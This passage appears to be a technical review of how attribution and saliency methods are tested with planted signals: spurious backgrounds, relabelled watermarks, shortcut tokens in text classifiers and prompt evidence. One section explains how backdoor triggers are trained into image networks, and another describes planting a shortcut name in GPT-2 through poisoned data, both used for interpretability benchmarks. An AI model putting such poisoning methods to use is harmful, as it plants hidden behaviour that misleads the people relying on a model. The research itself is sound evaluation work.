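| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Six other methods scored between 0.44 and 0.69 on the first mask and between 0.80 and 0.85 on the second. (SmoothGrad-Squared here is the square of the finished SmoothGrad map, unlike the version that Hooker and colleagues tested.) A map of random noise had a similarity of nearly zero. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can reveal a spurious background, though participants in their user study did not reliably reject the network after seeing such maps.

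VarGrad ranked near the bottom with the first mask and at the top with the second. One likely reason is that VarGrad concentrates its scores in few pixels, so its maps don't resemble an evenly bright background even if every highlighted pixel is in the right place.

The second mask has a more basic problem because it is made from the method's own map, so it mostly measures whether adding an animal changes the rest of the map. An edge detector would score well, since the edges of the bamboo are the same with or without a dog. Guided backpropagation scored 0.82, even though its maps barely change when the model's weights are randomized.

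Random noise is also too easy a control for this measure. In another experiment in the paper, the team computed gradient maps of clothing pictures for two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The two networks' maps had a similarity of 0.70, higher than the gradient's 0.62 on the background mask, although their pixel rankings had a correlation of only 0.001. A similarity of 0.6 or 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a map shows what a network uses.

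### Whether the networks relied on the background alone

Zhou and colleagues re-examined the second step of the test and found that a network trained on the dogs and birds was highly accurate on backgrounds alone, on animals alone, and on both together. The 97% result shows that the background is sufficient for the network, but a network can use two cues even when either is sufficient alone. If it does, a map that highlights the dog as well as the bamboo is correct, yet it scores lower under the first mask for including the dog.

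They also point out that a background with a dog cut out of it still shows the dog's outline. A network could recognise the dog from that shape, as with mask leakage in ROAR, so a map that covers everything except the dog doesn't prove that the network ignores dogs.

A third objection to both datasets is that a network can use the absence of a feature as evidence, as with the null block in BlockMNIST. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A map of a negative image may then be right to highlight the empty space at the top. Yang and Kim, and Adebayo and colleagues, count only the region where the feature actually appears, so they could reject such a map. Zhou and colleagues count every region where any planted feature could appear, and they reassign the labels so that the original content can no longer support high accuracy.

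Their criticism of BAM is narrower. Yang and Kim's accuracy checks use images unlike the training data, such as scenes with no object, so a low score might come from distribution shift. The critics also say that a scene network can rely on the scene alone, even when a dog in the image would also give the answer.

This objection doesn't seem to matter much for the main pair of networks. By design, the scene carries no information about the object label, so an object network that is 91% accurate must be using the objects, whatever happens on unusual images. The series of dog networks depends more on the accuracy checks, but there is some evidence that distribution shift was not the main cause of the drop in accuracy. The network that had seen a dog in every training image lost only 2 percentage points when the dog was removed, although images without dogs were entirely new to it. The network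 that had seen dogs only in bamboo forests lost 19 points. It still recognised 78% of bamboo forests without the dog, so it was using both the dog and the rest of the scene.

BAM's comparisons between the object network and the scene network therefore still hold. Grad-CAM's maps change when there is a large change in what a network uses, while guided backpropagation's maps hardly change. Adebayo and colleagues' result supports only the weaker claim that most of the methods gave scores to a background the network could use. Their experiment can't show whether a method was right or wrong about the animal.

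Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested ten methods with a stricter check of what the network relied on. Their images contain a letter and two white boxes on a black background, in every combination, so they could change one shape at a time and see whether the network's prediction changed. When the prediction depended on a single shape, most methods did reasonably well on average, which roughly agrees with both earlier studies. When it depended on several shapes, such as whether both boxes were present, the methods often highlighted irrelevant shapes, and none met the usual standard of an overlap of more than half between the highlighted region and the correct one.

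### Highlighting a signal because it is conspicuous

Even if a network relies on a planted signal, the map may highlight the signal only because it is easy to see, as red squares, captions and pasted dogs all are. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. One group of networks was trained with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so the watermark predicted the label. A second group was trained with it on half of each class, and a third group without it.

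The first group did use the watermark. Its accuracy, measured as the chance that a network rates a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark no longer predicted the label. The second group's accuracy stayed at about 89% on all three kinds of test data.

If maps show what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out mainly in the first group. But the five methods tested, which included integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in every group. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores, while 2% or 3% depended on whether the watermark had been informative in training or evenly spread across the classes. An edge filter, which uses no network, produced similar maps.

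The third group's maps may be right, because the watermark was new to those networks and did affect them. Their accuracy fell from 90% to 87% when half of the test images had watermarks. The second group's maps are harder to defend, because those networks had learned to handle the watermark and were equally accurate without it. One possible defence is that they still have to process the watermark to discount it.

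Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well as before, but the SHAP variant and one other method now gave the bright watermark less importance than the same area had without the watermark. For those methods, a pixel's score depended more on its stored value than on whether the feature was informative.

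This undermines the simplest version of the test, in which one network learns a visible signal and a map passes if it highlights that signal. All five methods would have passed with the first group alone. The test needs a second network, trained on a task where the signal doesn't help, as in BAM's model contrast score. Clark and colleagues did not include Grad-CAM or the plain gradient, the two methods least likely to highlight an irrelevant dog in BAM.

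## Forcing the model to use the planted signal

The dog-and-bird networks could use the animal as well as the background. Zhou and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by altering the labels. If a picture's original content no longer predicts its label, a network can reach high accuracy only by using the planted signal.

### Relabelling and marking

For a dataset with two classes, such as photographs of common terns and Forster's terns, the test has five steps.

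1. Keep each image's label with probability $r$ and switch it to the other class otherwise.
2. Alter part of the image in a way that depends on the new label. For example, stamp a watermark on every image whose new label is positive and leave the others alone.
3. Train a network on the altered images and the new labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on test images that went through steps 1 and 2.
5. If the accuracy is too high to explain without the watermark, compute attribution maps and measure how much of the score falls where the watermark can appear.

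Step 4 proves that the network relies on the watermark. Someone who recognised every tern would agree with the new labels only a fraction $r$ of the time. If $r$ is below one half, they would do better by always giving the opposite answer, which is right with probability $1-r$. Without the watermark, no model can therefore expect an accuracy above

$$p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$$

At $r = 0.7$, a network that identifies every bird correctly but ignores the watermark scores 70%, so a network that scores 98% must also be using the watermark. At $r = 0.5$, the bird gives no information about the label, so a network that ignores the watermark can score at most 50%.

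A network could beat the ceiling by luck on a small test set. In the bird experiments, each test set has 200 images, and an accuracy of 95% means at least 190 right answers. If $r = 0.5$ and the network ignores the watermark, the probability of that is

$$\sum_{n=190}^{200} \binom{200}{n} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{200} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-44}$$

As $r$ rises, high accuracy becomes weaker evidence that the network uses the watermark. At $r = 0.9$, a network that recognised every bird and ignored the watermark would still reach 95% accuracy in about one in 120 tests. At $r = 1$, high accuracy is no evidence that the network uses the watermark.

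This check has an advantage over the accuracy checks in earlier planted datasets because it shows the network only the kinds of images it saw in training.

### The share of the scores inside the altered region

A correct map may put its scores only in the joint effective region. The effective region of one alteration is the set of pixels it changes, and Zhou and colleagues define the joint effective region as the union of these regions over every alteration that an image of any class could receive. They use the union because a network may treat the absence of a watermark as evidence. If the watermark can land anywhere in a rectangle, the joint effective region includes the whole rectangle.

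If $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, $D$ is the number of pixels and $F$ is the region, the attribution share is

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

At $r = 0.5$, an accurate network has nothing useful to look at outside the region, so the share should be close to 1.

The baseline is a map of random scores. Its scores are equally large on average everywhere, so the region's expected share is the fraction of the image it covers. For a region covering 40% of the image, a random map scores about 40%. If the region covered the whole image, every map would score 100%, so a share is hard to interpret without the region's size.

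Conversely, a good map should give little importance to a planted feature that is unrelated to the label, such as a white border on randomly chosen images. Zhou and colleagues tested this only on text. The evenly spread watermark in the study by Clark and colleagues amounts to the same test for images, and all five of their methods failed it.

### Bird photographs with hidden artefacts

The image experiments imitate a familiar problem, in which a network seems superhuman at a hard task because of an artefact in the data. To find a hard task, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on a standard bird dataset and picked the four pairs of species it confused most. They then collected 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr and used 1,000 per species to train a ResNet-34 from random weights.

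They used five alterations:

- blurring everything outside a central circle
- dimming the centre of the image
- shifting the colours in a vertical stripe
- replacing some pixels in a vertical stripe with random colours
- stamping "IMG" and four random digits somewhere inside a rectangle

They trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of similar species and a random alteration, with $r = 0.5$ and only the positive images altered. The analysis covers only the 70% of networks that passed 95% accuracy. They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP.

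None of the five methods consistently gave the region a share near 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. At those averages, a typical pixel inside the region scored about 3.3 times as high as one outside it. That is clearly better than random, but almost a third of the total score fell on pixels that could not have helped the network. SHAP's results also depended heavily on the kind of alteration, which someone searching for an unknown artefact would not know in advance.

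The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network predicts "negative" by default unless it detects a watermark. Methods such as LIME are also limited because they work by covering parts of the image. They can remove the evidence for "positive" by covering a watermark, but they cannot create a watermark by covering an empty corner, so the output barely changes and the corner gets a low score. A person looking at such a map would see highlights on the bird and misunderstand why the network predicted "negative".

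Clark and colleagues later found the same asymmetry with other methods. Their informative watermark had a fixed position, so its absence indicated "cat" as reliably as its presence indicated "dog". Yet the methods assigned that area only about half as much importance when the watermark was absent as when it was present.

### Fainter signals and half-trained networks

As a network learns to use the planted signal, its accuracy on the relabelled images rises, and the share of attribution on that signal should rise too. Zhou and colleagues tested this by computing attribution maps at intermediate stages of training. The share rose most consistently for SHAP with the watermark, and the trend was weak or noisy for the other methods and alterations.

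The test images stay the same throughout training, so the watermark's visibility cannot explain SHAP's rise between two stages of one network. The rise must reflect something that the network learned. This is consistent with the finding that visibility strongly affects SHAP maps, since a score can depend on both.

The team tested visibility directly by training groups of five networks with the same alteration in the same region but at different strengths. For example, the height of the watermark's text ranged from 7 to 15 pixels, and the proportion of randomly coloured pixels from 2% to 10%. SHAP's share for the watermark grew with the size of the text, but no other combination showed a consistent increase. SHAP was therefore weakest on small watermarks, although people need attribution maps most for artefacts they would not notice themselves.

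Some artefacts, such as a change in brightness, have no outline. In a second experiment with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. The networks clearly used this signal, because their accuracy, measured in the same way as for the watermark, fell from 97% to 64% when brightness no longer predicted the class. The team then measured what share of the importance each method gave to lightness, as opposed to hue and saturation. Four of the five methods gave lightness a higher share in brighter images and a lower share in darker ones, whether or not the network had learned to use brightness.

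### A comparison with Shapley values

Above $r = 0.5$, the bird carries some information too, and there is no single correct division of credit between the bird and the planted signal. Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to set a limit. They treat the altered region $M$ and the rest of the image $O$ as two players who earn the network's accuracy together. If $a(F)$ is the accuracy when only the features in $F$ are available, the value of the region is

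$$v(M) = \frac{1}{2}\big[a(M) - a(\varnothing) + a(M \cup O) - a(O)\big]$$

and the value of $O$ follows by exchanging the two letters. For a perfect classifier, $a(M \cup O) = 1$. With no features it can only guess, so $a(\varnothing) = 0.5$. The planted signal determines the label completely, so $a(M) = 1$. The bird alone allows at most $r$, so $a(O) \le r$. This gives

$$v(M) \ge \frac{1.5 - r}{2}, \qquad v(M) + v(O) = \frac{1}{2}$$

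Dividing the first by the second gives a lower bound of $1.5 - r$ on the region's share of the credit. The bound is 100% at $r = 0.5$, 80% at $r = 0.7$ and 50% at $r = 1$.

The team trained 120 networks with $r$ between 0.5 and 1, and all exceeded 95% accuracy. For watermarks, SHAP's share fell as $r$ rose, as expected. The plain gradient also followed the predicted range, but only for images that contained the watermark. The other alterations showed no such trend, even with SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values. Half of the networks had to separate species that look very different, such as a common tern and a fish crow. The maps showed no clear difference between these networks and the others, although these networks can get more information from the bird and might rely less on the watermark.

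Zhou and colleagues find this inconsistency concerning. However, their Shapley values divide accuracy over a whole dataset between two regions, while SHAP divides one output among thousands of pixels, so the two measure different things.

Their definition of "available" also causes problems at high $r$. To avoid the distribution shift that blacking out the other pixels would cause, they take two images that agree on the features in $F$ and compare the network's prediction for one with the label of the other. Consider a network at $r = 1$ that recognises every bird and ignores the watermark. All images with a watermark are positive, and the network calls them all positive, so this calculation gives $a(M) = 1$ and assigns the watermark half of the credit, whereas a faithful map would give it none. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation is counter-intuitive and leave open whether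 it is reasonable. The results near $r = 0.5$, where the network has to use the planted signal, are much easier to interpret.

### Whether a share near 1 is a fair demand

Even at $r = 0.5$, a faithful map may not reach 100%. High accuracy shows that the watermark decides the class, but attribution methods usually explain a score that can also vary within a class. Suppose a network computes

$$f(x) = 10m - 5 + b$$

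where $m$ is 1 if there is a watermark and 0 otherwise, and $b$ depends on the bird and lies between $-2$ and $2$. The network answers "positive" when $f$ is above zero, so it is always right and the bird never changes an answer. But the bird does change $f$, and a faithful map of $f$ should give it some importance.

Zhou and colleagues also consider whether features outside the region distract the network and cause its remaining errors. They answer that this affects at most 5% of cases, and that users mainly need to know where the other 95% comes from. That is a good reason to want the watermark ranked highest on the map, but a weaker reason to want nothing else highlighted.

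The formula also penalizes faint noise heavily. If the region covers a tenth of the image and its pixels all score 1, while every other pixel scores 0.1, the region's share is only 53%, even though a viewer would spot it at once. With Grad-CAM, the share drops because the blocks of its coarse grid extend past the edge of a narrow stripe.

For these reasons, a share of 69% could mean a serious error or a small one spread over many pixels. Comparisons within one method are harder to dismiss, because background noise doesn't explain why a method shows a watermark that is present but misses the place where one is absent, or why its map hardly changes while the network learns to use the signal.

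Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, raise another objection to planted datasets, including this one. A network can reach high accuracy without using all of the planted features. They trained a network to 100% accuracy on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge, and found that it used only the objects at the edge. This objection mostly doesn't affect the attribution share, because a map that highlights only the used part of a region still scores 100%. But a map that highlights only the unused part also scores 100%, so the share cannot detect errors inside the region.

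The networks are unusual, too. At $r = 0.5$, learning about birds does not help them predict the labels, whereas a cancer detector that exploits a timestamp has probably also learned something about tumours. A method might easily find a watermark when the network uses nothing else but miss it when it is one of many cues. The planted artefacts are also artificial, and Zhou and colleagues propose using image generators to make more realistic ones.

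### Backdoor triggers as planted signals

Backdoor attacks, which come from computer security research, plant a decisive signal in a network. The attacker stamps a pattern, called a trigger, on a small fraction of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained network classifies ordinary images correctly but assigns any image with the trigger to the chosen class. For example, it might classify a picture of a harvester as "tench", a kind of fish, when the trigger is present. As with reassigned labels, the original content of the picture cannot explain the answer.

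In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) built 36 such networks on ImageNet and tested seven methods. They drew a box around the highlighted part of each map and divided its overlap with the trigger's box by the total area the two boxes cover, so a score of 1 is a perfect match. The table gives some results for a square trigger in the corner of the image, with its side length in pixels.

| Method | VGG-16, 20 | VGG-16, 60 | ResNet-50, 20 | ResNet-50, 60 |
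|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Occlusion | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Feature ablation | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| LIME | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

(Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the maps of the two methods in its name. Occlusion and feature ablation cover parts of the image and record the change in output.)

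A different method scores best in each of the four columns, and Grad-CAM comes last in three and first in the fourth. Guided backpropagation scores best in the first column, although its maps hardly change when someone randomizes a network's weights. It may have found the trigger simply because a plain square has sharp edges. The measure also requires a map to cover the whole trigger, even though the network may not need all of it, and one stray highlight can enlarge the box. Lin and colleagues concluded that six of the seven methods failed to highlight the trigger completely.

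A second check replaced the pixels inside the box with those of the original image and measured how often the network returned to the right class. For the 20-pixel trigger on VGG-16, it did so for 98% of images with LIME's box and 63% with Grad-CAM's. The new pixels come from a real photograph, so the check avoids the grey filling used in older deletion tests.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) extended this idea in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They restored the top-scored pixels a few percent at a time. If the map is good, this should lower support for the chosen class and bring back support for the true class. Requiring both guards against methods that borrow from adversarial attacks, which might find pixels that disrupt the network's output without finding the trigger. They also measured recall, the fraction of the trigger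 that the top-scored pixels cover.

Their networks still classified clean images well. On ImageNet, one with a backdoor got 71.7% right, compared with 72.4% for a normal network, and adding the trigger made it assign 99.8% of images to the chosen class. The team tested nine methods on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a collection of traffic signs. Methods based on plain gradients did best on CIFAR-10, while methods related to integrated gradients did best on traffic signs and were the most stable across datasets. Grad-CAM and a similar method were generally weaker. SmoothGrad was among the best at locating the important pixels.

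This ranking nearly reverses that of the BAM benchmark, where Grad-CAM came close to first. The reason may be that BAM's pasted dogs filled large blocks of the image, which suit Grad-CAM's coarse grid, while a trigger can vary from one pixel to the next. Yang and colleagues also used results on the same benchmark to choose settings for each family of methods, such as whether to ignore the signs of the scores. They did not test LIME or SHAP.

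They found that making a trigger more visible did not make it easier for the methods to locate. SHAP's results for small and large watermarks suggest the opposite, so the effect of visibility probably depends on the method and the signal.

### Following the network as it learns

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a trigger's score changes when the network's behaviour changes, rather than how large the score should be. One test trains a backdoor into a normal network and saves copies along the way. Another shows a finished network between 10% and 100% of the trigger. In both, the part of the trigger that falls among the top-scored tenth of the pixels should grow along with the probability of the chosen class. A third test uses no trigger and checks whether the maps stabilise as training converges.

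The score for each test is a correlation, where 1 means that the two quantities rise and fall together. Across the three tests, integrated gradients averaged 0.82 on MNIST and 0.62 on CIFAR-10, and its combination with SmoothGrad-Squared averaged 0.86 and 0.71. Occlusion also did well. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored lowest on Tiny ImageNet, the most complex of the three image collections.

This result conflicts less with SHAP's first place in the bird experiments than it seems to, because the two teams used different algorithms under the same name. Kernel SHAP is the LIME-style regression. The version that Zhou and colleagues used averages gradients between the image and other images, so it is closely related to integrated gradients.

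In one example, the plain gradient had a correlation of 0.98 as the network learned the trigger but −0.88 as more of the trigger appeared. Saturation could cause the negative correlation, since the gradient shrinks once the network's confidence is very high. A map could also have a correlation close to 1 while missing most of the trigger, for example if it covered 5% of the trigger at first and 15% at the end.

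*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) applies a similar idea to a watermark on photographs of horses and zebras. It uses a version of layer-wise relevance propagation and ranks 12 image segments by importance. When a quarter of the images had the watermark, the watermark already ranked about 2.3 on average, although the accompanying change in accuracy was only 3.6%. As watermarks became more common, that change grew to 50%, but the average rank improved only to about 1.5. At 50%, the network used the watermark alone and classified every clean image as a horse. The ranking revealed the watermark's influence early, but it was a poor measure of how far the network relied on it.

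Most backdoor tests are biased toward signals that work in any picture. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) compares four kinds of backdoor. In two, the trigger alone can produce the chosen class, while in the other two its effect depends on the surrounding content. One of the latter, WaNet, slightly warps the picture, so there is no separate object to highlight. The paper concludes that tests based on simple stamps cover only half of the problem. The bird experiments did include alterations to existing content, such as blurring and colour shifts, but SHAP showed the expected trends only for the stamped watermark.

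### A dry run before real use

Because rankings change from one network and signal to the next, a developer cannot simply pick the winner of a published benchmark. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real model, developers train models that are guaranteed to use certain known features and check that their chosen method highlights them.

For the cancer detector, a hospital could reassign the labels of its own X-rays, add a timestamp to those whose new label is "cancer", and train the same type of network on them. If the maps missed the timestamp, or the empty corner in the other images, the hospital would have good reason not to trust them with the real detector. If the maps highlighted the timestamp, the hospital would still need to train a second network, with the timestamp equally common in both classes, to check that the method was not just responding to a conspicuous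 mark.

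## Planted shortcut words in text classifiers

An experimenter can plant a signal in text by inserting special words into some training examples, or by swapping existing words for others, so that the planted words decide the label. The test then proceeds as it does for images, and a good attribution method should rank the planted words above all others.

Text classifiers also pick up shortcuts that nobody planted. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) mention film-review classifiers that largely ignore the review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". They also show how much attribution methods can disagree. In one review, the gradient method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score of any word, LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspected that the classifier associated certain names with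 a label could not have used these scores to confirm it or rule it out.

### Three kinds of shortcut

Bastings and colleagues, who presented their work at the EMNLP conference in 2022, used made-up tokens that occur nowhere in the original texts. If we call them A, B and C, the shortcuts were:

- **Single token:** A means one label and B means the other.
- **Token in context:** A and B determine the label only if C is also in the text.
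- **Ordered pair:** the text contains both A and B, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The second and third kinds imitate ratings in reviews, where a "3" alone does not make a review negative and the meaning of "3 out of 10" depends on word order.

The team took random texts from a real dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions, set the labels to match, and added the results to the original data, making it 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not reveal the label. They did this with short film-review sentences (SST2), full film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. They trained an LSTM and BERT, a transformer, on each version.

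They checked that the models had learned the shortcuts by testing them on texts that all contained one. Every model trained with shortcuts classified at least 99.7% of these texts correctly, while models trained on the original data got 50%. Because the labels were unrelated to the original wording, this is the same kind of proof that Zhou and colleagues obtained by reassigning labels. But these models also had to learn the real task from the unaltered texts, and their accuracy on it fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average. This makes them closer to a realistic classifier than the bird networks, which had only the planted signal to learn.

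Two measures summarise each ranking. Precision is the share of the top $k$ tokens that belong to the shortcut, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Mean rank is the average position of the lowest-ranked shortcut token. If a method ranks the two tokens of a pair 1st and 40th, its precision is 50% and its rank is 40. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so small scores on many other words don't worsen them, although they do reduce the attribution share.

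### Turning a gradient into one score per word

A neural network represents each word as an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. The gradient for word $i$ is therefore also a list, $g_i = (g_{i1}, \dots, g_{id})$, which has to become a single score. Three common choices are the L2 norm, the mean, and the product with the embedding $x_i$, known as gradient times input:

$$\|g_i\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k g_{ik}^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{d}\sum_k g_{ik}, \qquad g_i \cdot x_i$$

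The norm is never negative, but the other two can be. The table shows precision on the full film reviews, in percent. A random ranking scored 1% or less with the LSTM.

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 100 | 50 | 52 | 99 | 87 | 96 |
| Gradient, mean | 25 | 27 | 20 | 41 | 38 | 41 |
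| Gradient times input | 100 | 35 | 81 | 59 | 35 | 50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 100 | 67 | 79 | 59 | 35 | 50 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder-word baseline | 100 | 71 | 81 | 99 | 64 | 61 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 100 | 66 | 80 | 99 | 77 | 71 |

For BERT, the L2 norm reached at least 99% in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had used the mean instead, because the L2 norm cannot show which label a word supports. They found planted single tokens in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute that low rate to using the mean.

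The mean's failures on BERT look like the sign problem that affects ROAR. With single tokens in SST2, the mean ranked the planted token first 41% of the time, but the token's average rank was 12. Its average rank was therefore about 20 when it was not first, which is near the bottom of the list because the texts average 20 words (BERT splits some words, so its lists are slightly longer). A token that low in a signed ranking probably has a large negative score, which suggests that the method's scores reflected the token's importance but often had the wrong sign.

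The L2 norm did much worse with the LSTM. It usually found only one token of a two-token shortcut, and in the Wikipedia comments it found single tokens only 37% of the time. No method was consistently best for the LSTM. Gradient times input did best on ordered pairs in SST2 (92%). In the Wikipedia comments, integrated gradients did best on ordered pairs (95%) and LIME on tokens in context (96%). Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections carry information past each layer unchanged.

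Which method does better can also depend on the measure. For the LSTM on full reviews with the tokens-in-context shortcut, integrated gradients had a precision of 71%, compared with 50% for the L2 norm. But to find both tokens, a reader would have to go through an average of 113 words in the integrated gradients ranking and only 22 in the L2 ranking.

Other settings that papers often leave unexplained also had large effects. With BERT and single tokens, integrated gradients found 59% of the tokens in full reviews with a baseline of zeros, 99% with BERT's mask token and 28% with its padding token. In SST2 the figures were 29%, 71% and 79%, so the padding token was the worst baseline for full reviews but the best for SST2. Explaining the predicted probability instead of the raw class score reduced precision from 70% to 28% for single tokens in the Wikipedia comments. On the same task, LIME's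 precision rose from 67% to 98% when it used 1,000 altered copies instead of 100. Increasing integrated gradients from 100 to 1,000 steps made almost no difference.

All these figures come from one training run per model. The experiments also lack a second model for which the same tokens are uninformative, so some of the high scores may reflect how unusual the tokens are, as with the conspicuous watermark.

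### Attention to "a" and "the"

Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. The articles were then the only words that could predict the label. An LSTM with an attention layer classified over 97% of the test reviews correctly, so it must have been using the articles.

The classifier's attention weights barely reflected its reliance on articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, whereas a faithful attribution would have given them nearly all of it.

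In a second experiment, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. The team changed every article in the other half to "a" or "the" at random. A good attribution method should highlight the informative articles and ignore the same words in the other half. The team trained 11 models for each version. The table gives the mean share of attention and, where available, its standard deviation, in percent.

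| Informative articles | Attention to informative articles | Their share of words | Attention to uninformative articles | Their share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3 ± 2.4 | 7.9 | – | – |
| First half only | 15.9 ± 25.7 | 4.1 | 5.9 ± 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second half only | 12.0 ± 8.4 | 3.8 | 12.6 | 4.1 |

The uninformative articles received slightly more attention on average when the informative ones were in the second half. When the informative articles were in the first half, the results varied widely between runs. The first model trained put almost all its attention on the right words, but later models did not. One run near 90% and ten near 8.5% would produce roughly the mean and spread in the table. Someone who had trained only the first model might have concluded that attention is an excellent attribution method.

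Attention probably did poorly because the attention layer operates on the LSTM's output at each position, which already mixes in information from neighbouring words. Attention to "beer" in "the beer" may therefore be how the model detects "the". In that case, the model would be working properly, but its attention weights would still mislead anyone who read them as scores for words. Attention did much better under recursive ROAR, but that doesn't guarantee that it will find a known signal.

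### Models that select their own evidence

Rationale models build the explanation into the classifier. One network selects some of the words, and a second network predicts the label from those words alone. Because the second network has no other input, this design seems to make the explanation faithful.

Zhou and colleagues tested two versions of the model on the same beer reviews. One learns which words to select by reinforcement learning. The other replaces the yes-or-no choice for each word with a continuous approximation, so it can be trained with ordinary gradient methods. They set each model to select a fixed share of the words, from 7% to 15%. All the models exceeded 97% accuracy, and all but one selected the articles almost perfectly. The exception was a continuous model with the lowest selection rate, which tended to pick the first few words of a review, including some articles.

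When only half of the articles were informative, the models selected almost only articles, but they sometimes chose uninformative ones and missed informative ones, especially with reinforcement learning. Selecting an uninformative article is arguably more misleading than selecting a random noun, because a reader would reasonably conclude that the article had influenced the prediction. The second network receives every selected word but can ignore some of them, so the design guarantees only that the evidence is somewhere in the selection.

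### Actor names in GPT-2

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a weaker and more natural shortcut in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They replaced actors' names in film reviews so that one name appeared in positive reviews and another in negative ones. In the main experiments, about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews contained a planted name.

That was enough to change the model's behaviour. Replacing the original names with the "bad" actor's name reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%. Using the "good" actor's name reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. When the planted names occurred in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review whose planted name pointed to the wrong label.

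Eshuijs and colleagues computed attribution scores for 1,000 positive reviews twice, once with the bad actor's name and once with a random name in the same place. A useful method should score the bad actor's name higher. The random name provides a control that the tests with made-up tokens lacked, since both versions contain a name but only one name is a shortcut. The researchers used absolute scores, so a wrong sign did not count against a method.

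LIME separated shortcut names from random ones better than integrated gradients did. A new method, head-based token attribution, measures how much evidence for either label certain attention heads (the units that move information between words) take from each word. It was about as likely as LIME to score a shortcut name above a random one, and the gap between its typical scores for the two groups was wider. It needs one pass through the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

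The new method had an advantage because its inventors designed it after finding the heads that process these names in the same kind of model. Disabling those heads reduced the average accuracy loss from 30 points to 6, so the heads do matter. But Eshuijs and colleagues warn that their method might highlight a sentence's final full stop if the model gathers information from the whole sentence there.

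### Evidence planted in a prompt

Large language models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, so an experimenter can plant the decisive evidence there. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts in which every example but one fits two rules. For instance, "aa" becoming "aaaa" fits both "add two letters" and "double the letters". The remaining example, such as "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", shows that the first rule is right. The attribution method has to identify that example.

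The experiments covered six models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the tasks. Erasing one example at a time and measuring the change in the answer's probability generally worked best. Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm usually did best and integrated gradients worst. On larger models, gradient methods tended to do worse, while asking the model which example had helped most worked better.

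On four of five tasks with the smallest model, even erasure ranked the decisive example first only 50% to 56% of the time. Ye and colleagues found that the model had a default rule for each task. In one task, when they left out the decisive example, the model still answered 98% of the questions correctly when its default rule was correct, but only 0.5% when the other rule was.

This makes the test's answer key questionable. The two rules were right equally often, so the decisive example was needed for only about half the questions, and a perfectly faithful method might rank it first only about half the time. The experimenter has to check both that a model answers correctly with the evidence and that it fails without it. Bastings and colleagues made the second check by testing models trained without the shortcut.

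The test is also harder to interpret when a model reasons in writing before it answers. With a 27-billion-parameter model that reasoned step by step, erasure assigned 82% of the importance to the model's own reasoning. It ranked the decisive example in the top two 17% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, while the gradient norm did so 38% of the time. The model may be relying on its reasoning instead of the original example when it writes its answer, so the correct attribution is unclear.

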